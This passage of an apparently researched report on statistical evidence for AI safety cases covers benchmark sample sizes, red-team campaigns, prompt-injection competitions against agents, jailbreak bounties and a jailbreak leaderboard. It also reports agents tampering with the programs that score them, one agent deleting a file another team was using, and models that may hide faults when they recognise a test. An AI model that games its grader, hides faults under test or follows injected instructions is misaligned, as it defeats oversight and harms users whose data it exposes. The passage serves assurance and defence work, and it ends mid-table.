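Most of Kaur's examples set pₛ to half of pᵤ, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the safe rate is 0.5%, a clean run on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.07, and a reviewer who began at even odds should put the probability that the model is unsafe at 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. A clean run is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because it was likely whether or not the model was safe.

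Solving for n gives the number of trials needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / (pᵤ − pₛ)

| What a clean result should achieve | pᵤ = 1% | pᵤ = 0.1% | pᵤ = 0.01% | pᵤ = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
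| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A reviewer can derive the threshold from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds of "unsafe" are O, the clean result has to bring the ratio down to 1/(L × O). Someone who considers a wrongful release a hundred times as bad, and starts at even odds, needs the bottom row of the table.

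Any limit on the number of trials implies a rate below which a clean benchmark cannot meet the threshold. With at most 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a developer who could afford ten times as many trials would lower the minimum rate tenfold. But a harm with a rate of one in ten million would still require about 14 million clean trials to halve the odds.

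These numbers apply to judging one system against a stated rate. Comparing two systems takes many more trials, because both measured rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between models, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A benchmark can be large enough to support a safety claim about one model but too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor.

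### When a single failure favours the safer hypothesis

If exactly one of the n trials ends in failure, the likelihood ratio becomes

Λ₁ = (pᵤ / pₛ) × [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor favours "unsafe", since an unsafe system is more likely to fail on any given trial. The second favours "safe", since the other n − 1 trials were clean. With 520 prompts and a safe rate of half the unsafe rate, the two results compare as follows:

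| Unsafe rate | Ratio after a clean test | Ratio after exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

At an unsafe rate of about 0.133%, the ratios are 0.71 and 1.41. One is the reciprocal of the other, so a clean sheet and a single failure have equal weight in opposite directions. Kaur calls this the crossing rate, and to a close approximation it is

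ln(pᵤ / pₛ) / [2n(1 − pₛ / pᵤ)]

Below the crossing rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean test. At twice the crossing rate, about 0.27%, one failure gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for either hypothesis. Above that, a single failure favours the safer hypothesis. For example, if the unsafe rate is 1%, an unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 trials and a safe one between two and three times. The probability of exactly one failure is about 3% for the unsafe model and 19% for the safe one.

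Kaur says that at a 1% rate a clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but both results are evidence of safety at that rate, so the comparison does not show that a clean test outweighs evidence of danger. The two results support opposite conclusions only at rates below 0.27%.

One leak still refutes the claim that the helpdesk agent never leaks, because that claim sets the safe rate at zero. In Kaur's examples, a safe system also fails, but half as often as an unsafe one. A single failure also counts towards "unsafe" if the safe rate is merely close to zero. With the same 520 trials and unsafe rate of 1%, but a safe rate of 1 in 100,000, one failure gives a ratio of about 5.5 in favour of "unsafe", up from 0.15. The ratio after a clean test changes much less, from 0.07 to 0.005, because the unsafe rate largely determines how surprising a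 clean test is.

A safety case should therefore fix both rates before the test begins. A developer who chose them afterwards could set the unsafe rate so high that almost any small number of failures would count as evidence of safety.

### Discrimination and positive controls

The rates pᵤ and pₛ depend on the prompts, the scoring and the testers' methods as well as on the system. Kaur therefore replaces pᵤ with q₁, the chance that a whole test procedure produces a failure if the system is unsafe, and pₛ with q₀, the chance that it does so if the system is safe. The formula for a clean result otherwise stays the same.

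Suppose a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. A single clean campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and takes a reviewer from even odds to a 10% probability that the agent is unsafe. A benchmark with an unsafe rate of 0.1% and a safe rate half as high would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. Now suppose the campaign would also "break" 85% of safe agents, perhaps because its monitor flags any reply with an eight-digit number, including the company's own phone number. The ratio is 0.1/0.15, and the reviewer only gets down to 40%. (Kaur puts the gap between two such campaigns at two orders of magnitude, but on a logarithmic scale these numbers give a factor of about five.)

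An attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, is at best an estimate of q₁. Even if a red team reports a 90% success rate against weak systems, a clean result from it may mean almost nothing, so the reader of a safety case also needs q₀.

To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a system already known to have the fault. The helpdesk company could build 20 versions of its agent with planted leaks and see how many the red team finds. If the team finds 18, the estimate of q₁ is 90%, although with so few versions the true figure could be as low as about 72%. If q₁ is 72% and q₀ is still 10%, a clean campaign gives a ratio of 0.31 instead of 0.11. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, and a model that recognises a test may hide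 its faults. Either effect would make the estimate of q₁ too high. Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is safe.

### Counting independent trials

All of these formulas assume independent trials. Testers often write a few dozen templates and generate many variants of each, and an agent that handles one variant well will probably handle the others from that template well too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between them. If the helpdesk company's 3,000 runs come from 120 templates with 25 variants each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The runs are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound on the leak rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends statistical models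 that include the correlation directly.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, show how strongly failures can cluster. They gave three language models about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems, changing only the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one fraction was 2/7. A tester who happened to leave out that value would have measured a far lower failure rate and seen no sign that anything was missing.

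The definition of a trial also matters. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. A second independent trial requires starting again from scratch, preferably with a different tester. In the November 2026 round of public red-teaming on *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages broke a model's safeguards, and 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once. Anyone who quotes either rate in a safety case has to specify the unit.

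Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on its model Claude 2. Four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between about 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Without that number, readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

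The same tracker has current figures for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that was asked to free space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

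Testing can measure failures this common, since a few hundred independent runs would probably reveal even a rate of 0.8%. Here too, the difficulty is that the runs are not fully independent, because the scenarios share 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8%. For a claim about new kinds of task, the effective number of trials is closer to 25 than to the number of runs. Even if the 25 scenarios were independent, an agent that cheated in none of them could still cheat in 11% of similar scenarios.

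### Test prompts and ordinary use

Littlewood and Strigini warned that the measured reliability of conventional software varies considerably from one user to another. The same is true of an agent, and in principle the difference between users has no limit. If an agent leaks only when emails are in Portuguese, and the test contains no Portuguese emails, the agent could pass any number of runs and still leak on every Portuguese email.

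Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public benchmark, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is expected, because the benchmarks imitate people with bad intentions, which most users don't have. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur would need a large public collection of attack traffic to measure that, and none seems to exist.

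Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. They object to calling these rates probabilities of unsafe behaviour, and recommend combining them with estimates of how often each kind of request occurs in practice. Once request frequency is included, systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in risk. Suppose half of a helpdesk test is routine emails and half is complaints. Agent A leaks on 2% of the routine emails and on no complaints, while agent B does the reverse, so both score 1%. If complaints make up a tenth of the real mail, A will leak on 1.8% of all emails and B on 0.2%.

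Another response is to state exactly which distribution the bound covers. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a method that links related prompts in a network and draws whole conversations from it. The simplest simulated attacker picks prompts at random, a stronger one follows the links, and the strongest chooses each prompt based on earlier moves. An AI judge labels the replies, and standard formulas turn the counts into upper and lower bounds on the chance of a catastrophic reply. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound exceeded 70% in one cybercrime setting. Such a bound is precise and defensible, but only for attackers who choose their prompts as the simulated ones do.

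### Methods that go beyond counting

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so even when a run is clean, testers can often calculate how likely a harmful reply was. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to predict failures at a much larger scale than they test. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

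Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the highest success probability among a set of queries tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. Suppose that the worst of 100 attack emails has a 10⁻⁶ chance of making the helpdesk agent leak, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The negative logarithm (base 10) has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The same factor gives about 2.7 for 10,000 emails and 1.8 for 100,000, so the company should expect the worst of 100,000 emails to succeed about 1.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values and tested it on Anthropic models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

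A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety case, and about a third of the forecasts of the worst query's success rate were too low. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to that source. Jones and colleagues checked the method over at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast is still more informative than a bare count, because two agents with equally clean records can have very different forecasts.

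In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a minimum failure probability for a single prompt. They treat the possible replies as a tree that branches at each word, search the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful replies they find. Any harmful replies they miss would only raise the total, so the sum is a proven lower bound. For one dangerous request to a small Llama model, the tree search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million, while ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful reply and gave an upper bound of 5%. The lower bound refutes the claim that the model never gives a harmful reply to this request, if one accepts the list of three forbidden terms used to decide which replies were harmful. But the two bounds are five orders of magnitude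 apart, and a low lower bound is not evidence of safety.

Importance sampling makes rare failures more common in a test, then weights the results to correct for this. The model checker found that the original helpdesk agent leaks when an approval request times out and the agent retries. If timeouts occur in one in a thousand real cases, testers can force one in half of the test runs and give each leak a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Twenty such leaks in 1,000 runs would give an estimated rate of 20 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 4 in 100,000. At that rate, ordinary testing would produce an average of one leak in 25,000 runs.

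Kim and colleagues automated this for their mathematics problems. Their program tries random inputs, notes which values accompany failures, and samples those values more often in the next round. For one model and problem, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. For language models, the sampler can also be an altered copy of the model itself. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Angell and colleagues used examples of harmful output to steer a model towards more of it, which cut the number of samples 10- to 20-fold for harms with a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the model's weights, using a signal that does not require examples of the failure. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient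 as plain sampling. These were simple events whose true probability the researchers could establish independently, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid building a second model by repeatedly shifting computation to unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

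These methods can help a company use a stored failure to measure how often that failure happens, but they help much less with kinds of failure nobody has seen. When a round of Kim and colleagues' program finds no failures, the sampling does not change, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to analyse. In the helpdesk test, forcing timeouts in half of the 1,000 runs leaves only about 500 ordinary ones. If those are all clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of leaks by any other route, which is 150 times the rate the company has just measured for timeouts.

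## The view that a failed attack counts by the strength of the attacker

Clean runs on ordinary emails are weak evidence that the helpdesk agent will withstand a thief who keeps looking for an email that works. Supporters of the third view therefore consider who has already tried to break the agent. They argue that if testers at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as real attackers have tried and failed, real attackers will probably fail too.

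AISI lists "the failure of a well-incentivised red team to break safety methods" among the negative evidence that a safety case could use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) included a protection level called "Safety case with red team validation". At that level, the company would derive a robustness target from the safety case and release the model only after showing that the safeguards met it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer has this level. Google now uses red-teaming as part of a broader assessment of the remaining risk, which can also include the scale of the deployment and whether other companies' models offer the same capability with weaker protection. For the most dangerous capabilities, a safety case supplements that assessment.

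Red-team results matter more as models become more capable. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind calls for safety cases based on safeguards once a model has dangerous capabilities, and those safeguards need testing.

### What a red-team record has to contain

A transcript of a successful attack can persuade a reviewer who knows nothing about the tester, because the violation is there to read. A reviewer can judge unsuccessful attacks only by knowing who made them and under what conditions. The record of a failed campaign should therefore cover at least the following:

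| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Skill | Which comparable systems each tester has broken before |
| Access | What the testers knew about the safeguards, which routes into the system they could use, and which tools they had |
| Time | Hours per tester, and how the company measured them |
| Incentives | Wages, prizes, and any stake in the system's release |
| Stopping rule | What ended the campaign, and whether the company fixed this in advance |
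| Attempts | Every attempt and every campaign, including those that found nothing |
| Judging | Who or what decided whether an attack had worked, and how often that judgment was wrong |

Leaving out campaigns can be as misleading as leaving out transcripts. Suppose five teams test a leaky agent separately, and each has an 80% chance of finding the leak. There is a 67% chance that at least one team finds nothing. If the company files only that team's report, the reviewer sees a competent team's clean result and cannot know that other teams found the leak.

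### From testers' effort to a claim about attackers

A record of effort alone does not show that a system is safe enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the missing steps for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safety case's top-level claim is that the assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold.

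Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the protected assistant. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. Banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer adds a time penalty instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

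The next step converts this time into risk. Let p_pre(t) be the chance that an attacker succeeds after time t with an unprotected assistant, Q the number of requests the attacker makes per day, and E(r) the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The attacker has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later. The yearly risk is

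a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates this for the protected assistant and for a world without the assistant, and compares the difference with the threshold.

Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, and anyone who gets 100 requests answered has a 10% chance of succeeding. At five requests a day, getting 100 answers takes 20 days without safeguards. If 40% of attackers would persist that long, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8 a year. Suppose the red team needs 60 days to evade the safeguards for all 100 requests, so an attacker needs 80 days in total. If only 5% would persist for 80 days, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year.

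The accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the red team is. If real attackers could evade the safeguards in ten days, and 30% of them would persist for the resulting 30 days, the true figure would be 0.6, six times the estimate. Clymer and colleagues therefore include a separate claim that individual red-teamers are on average more competent than individual novices, and have competitive resources and good incentives. To support this claim, the developer hires contractors for their record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, replaces those who do much worse than the rest, and makes sure none of them owns shares in the company. The testers can attempt the requests in any order, which makes their task easier than a real attacker's.

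Even a very good team is small compared with the public, and a single outsider can publish a working method for everyone else to use. The developer in the example therefore keeps testing after release and commits to fixing or restricting the assistant within a month of a warning. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the safeguards collapse, so a month is fast enough. They call their calculation a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the evidence in the case is expert judgment.

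They also acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The helpdesk agent has this problem. One successful email can expose a customer's record, so the company does not have a month to respond.

### How weak attacks misled researchers from 2017 to 2020

Research on adversarial examples shows that a failed attack can be weak evidence that a defence works. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten with attacks that took the detector into account. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on an effect that deprived standard attack programs of the information they use to choose their next step, so the programs failed to find adversarial examples that still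 existed. New attacks broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

By 2020, researchers widely accepted that they should test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for that defence. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then re-examined 13 published defences whose designers had tried to do this, and broke all of them. Designers who hope that a defence works have little reason to keep attacking it once their first few attacks have failed.

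The same pattern appears in defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The original results accurately reported attacks that failed, but it was a mistake to treat those attacks as representative of what a determined person could do. A company makes the same mistake if it replays last year's red-team transcripts against a new release of its agent and counts the failed attacks as evidence that the release is robust. The replay shows only that the new release resists attacks designed for the old one.

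### Public competitions on attacking agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 AI models to break their rules in 44 simulated deployments. AI judges made the first decisions, and experts from British and American government institutes could review appeals. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, including at least one against every model for every type of forbidden behaviour.

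Direct messages to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of cases, while instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. A red team that could chat with the helpdesk agent but not email it as a stranger would have missed the more dangerous route. The organisers later replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. Most models broke nearly all of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, so a red team that found nothing in these systems would have been weak.

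*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up in which 464 participants attacked 13 models through emails, web pages and other outside material. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

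Here too, the success rate depends on the unit counted. Participants could try an attack many times before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Successes also kept coming at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, a team that stops after 100 independent attempts has a 61% chance of finding nothing, and one that stops after 600 has a 5% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a participant who finds something that works will reuse it, so a short campaign could find nothing even more often.

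The competition also showed that results can depend heavily on a few attackers. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with only small changes. Four of the five each came from a single participant, and the largest worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that participant had not signed up, several models might have looked considerably safer.

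Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages few real attackers would have. But they had only one turn to influence the agent, while a real attacker could send a second email after seeing the reply to the first.

### Bug bounties on safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly all requests in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty on an Anthropic safeguard, a pair of classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic selected 405 people from 800 applicants, described the system to them, and offered up to $15,000 for a method of extracting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological,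 radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated.

None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The most successful participant answered six questions in full detail across all reports combined. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and checked it against participants' own estimates, which may have been too high.

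The published details let readers judge how strong this clean result is as evidence. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result applies to a system that nobody would deploy. Anthropic paid out once an answer reached half the detail, which gave participants little reason to push further. In the most serious reports, participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on an implementation error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, though it would have been a failure in a safety case about the whole deployed system.

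If 183 people fail to find a universal jailbreak, a small fraction of similar people might still be able to find one. If that fraction were one in 500, there would be a 69% chance that none of the 183 could do it, but about ten of 5,000 similar attackers could after release.

Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight levels in February 2025. According to The Decoder, someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had together spent about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which ran the bounties, reports that there were 339 participants and that four teams passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. The tasks differed from those in the first bounty, but the two exercises involved a similar number of hours and ended in opposite results. A reviewer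 who saw only the first would have been too confident.

Anthropic has since brought in testers from outside the bounty programme. UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI red-teamed versions of the successor system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

### The AI Security Leaderboard

Bounties and competitions are hard to compare because the participants choose what to attack and for how long. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, gave every model the same attacks. The team at FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. A program generated 1,000 random combinations of them, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team ran these combinations against leading models in June and July 2026. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it passed two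 short screening tests and then obtained usable answers to at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five fields, such as explosives or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each field |
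| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each field |

The two columns of jailbreaks show how much the attacker's skill matters. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. A tester who tried 50 random combinations on Gemini would have had about a 40% chance of finding no universal jailbreak, even though almost half of the expert's choices worked.

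By the rule of three, finding no successes in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with up to 0.3% of all combinations working. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that could mean some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The cost estimate, which comes from the same sample, is a lower bound only for an attacker who searches the same pool in the same way. An attacker with a better method might spend much less.

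Errors in the automated grading also matter. The team checked 600 responses by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses. If the misses were evenly spread, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar. In biology the graders missed a third, so even a perfect attack would score about 67%. The misses are evidently not spread evenly, because the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of any in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence. The evidence is better for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the hand-checked responses included 200 from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none of those was a real jailbreak.

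Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale, and tested the models only in chat, without tools. They present the test as a minimum standard and say that passing it does not guarantee security. Since adaptive attacks broke earlier defences, a safety case could cite these zeros as evidence of resistance to an attacker who copies known techniques, but hardly to one who studies the system for a month.

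### Strong system, weak team or too little time

A campaign may fail because the system is strong, because the team lacks the skill to break it, or because the team stopped too soon. The transcripts alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability that the helpdesk agent has a leak. The reviewer believes there is a 60% chance that the team is capable of finding such a leak, and a 75% chance that a capable team would find it in the time available. The campaign would then catch a leaky agent only 45% of the time, so a clean result would lower the probability of a leak to 35%. If the reviewer became 95% sure that the team was capable, a clean result would lower it to 22%. If the company also gave the team enough time to raise a capable team's chance of success from 75% to 95%, a clean result would lower it to 9%.

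Supporters of this view reply that positive controls can show whether a team is capable. The AI Security Leaderboard in effect included two, because the same 1,500 combinations that failed against two models produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two others. The failures therefore cannot be due to incompetent attacks or a broken test. Calibration can also show how much time is enough. If a team needs 40 hours on average to break the previous release of the helpdesk agent, and its chance of success is the same in every hour, it would fail to break an equally weak new release in 47% of 30-hour campaigns and 14% of 80-hour campaigns.

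The reply works only if the practice target is about as hard to break as the real one. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on other vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time, but none of them worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A team that had proved itself on Qwen and then tried the same attacks on Opus would have reported no successful attacks. Yet other participants had found 44 attacks that broke Opus, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against every other model.

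A company would therefore do better to calibrate its red team on a recent release of its own agent that has a weakness the testers do not know about. The result would still apply only to the team and tools of that month. An attacker next year may have a stronger AI model to help with the search, so the company would have to repeat both the calibration and the campaign.

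## The view that resolving known failures builds the case

A company that has tested its helpdesk agent for a year has some clean results, but it has also found leaks, worked out why they happened and dealt with them. Supporters of the fourth view consider that history better evidence than the clean results. Their main method, eliminative argumentation, comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. Under this method, confidence in a claim grows only as people identify reasons to doubt it and then remove them. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein call a successful test meaningless by itself, because it counts as evidence only once someone explains which doubt it removes.

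### The Nimrod safety case

The method is meant to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. People who write a safety case usually want to show that the system is safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common criticisms of safety cases but accept confirmation bias as a credible one.

The best-known example is a Royal Air Force aircraft, Nimrod XV230, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who had led the official review of the accident, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

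The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, but the review concluded that it "missed the key dangers". The review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. It also compares the work to archaeology. As Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains, the task was to demonstrate safety from old design documents, when it should have been to look for gaps. The long clean record seems to have discouraged people from searching for the hazard.

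BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes eliminative argumentation, in which the engineer argues that the system is unsafe instead of safe, so that confirmation bias helps them find faults.

### From Bacon to a count of doubts

In 1620 Francis Bacon derided induction that simply lists positive instances. He thought that support for a general rule grows with the number of relevant circumstances in which it has held, and that a single counterexample refutes it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later made this more precise. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, retells one of Cohen's examples. To find out whether bees can tell colours apart, Karl von Frisch tested whether they would return to sugar on a piece of blue cardboard. He then varied the shape, smell and other features of the food source to check whether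 the bees were relying on those instead, which he could not have ruled out by repeating the first test.

Cohen orders the tests so that the variables most likely to refute a hypothesis come first. Each test varies everything the earlier ones varied, plus one more variable. A hypothesis that passes the first i of n tests has support i|n.

Goodenough and colleagues apply this notation to doubts. If people have identified n reasons to doubt a claim and eliminated i of them, confidence in the claim is i|n, read as "i out of n". Unlike a fraction, 2|4 can't be reduced to 1|2, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves only one. Nor is i|n the probability that the claim is true.

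Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, illustrate the difference with a program made of four blocks of code. Each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing an error that a single run would reveal. Before testing, the program has a 99.6% chance of containing no such error. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this only to 99.9%, but raises the count of eliminated doubts from 0|4 to 3|4. Repeating tests also affects the two measures differently. If the doubt is that 15,000 tests would reveal more than one failure, then 15,000 clean tests eliminate it, and another 15,000 add nothing to the count. On the statistical view, the additional tests would halve the upper bound on the failure rate.

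### Three kinds of defeater

Engineers call a recorded doubt of this sort a defeater. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three kinds by the part of the argument that they attack. The helpdesk company could have a failure record for each:

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Failure record | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A counterexample trace, replayed on the real agent, in which approval times out and a retry sends the message anyway | The claim is false. |
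| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | An adversarial example in which the classifier passes a draft with look-alike digits | The mail tool may hold every draft that the classifier flags, but that no longer shows that it holds all customer data. |
| Undermining | The evidence | A transcript from a test version with a planted leak, in which the agent spells out an account number and the monitor records nothing | A clean report that relied on the same monitor may be wrong. |

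Only the trace shows that the agent leaks. The adversarial example does not show that the agent would ever write such a draft, and the transcript comes from a version that the company deliberately broke. The example and the transcript still remove support for the claim, so a company that kept only records of leaks in the current release would discard two of the three defeaters.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies the same three kinds of doubt, about the claim, the evidence and the inference, even to formal proofs.

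### A count for the helpdesk agent

Suppose the company lists seven doubts about its requirement that no customer data leaves before a person has approved the message:

| Doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
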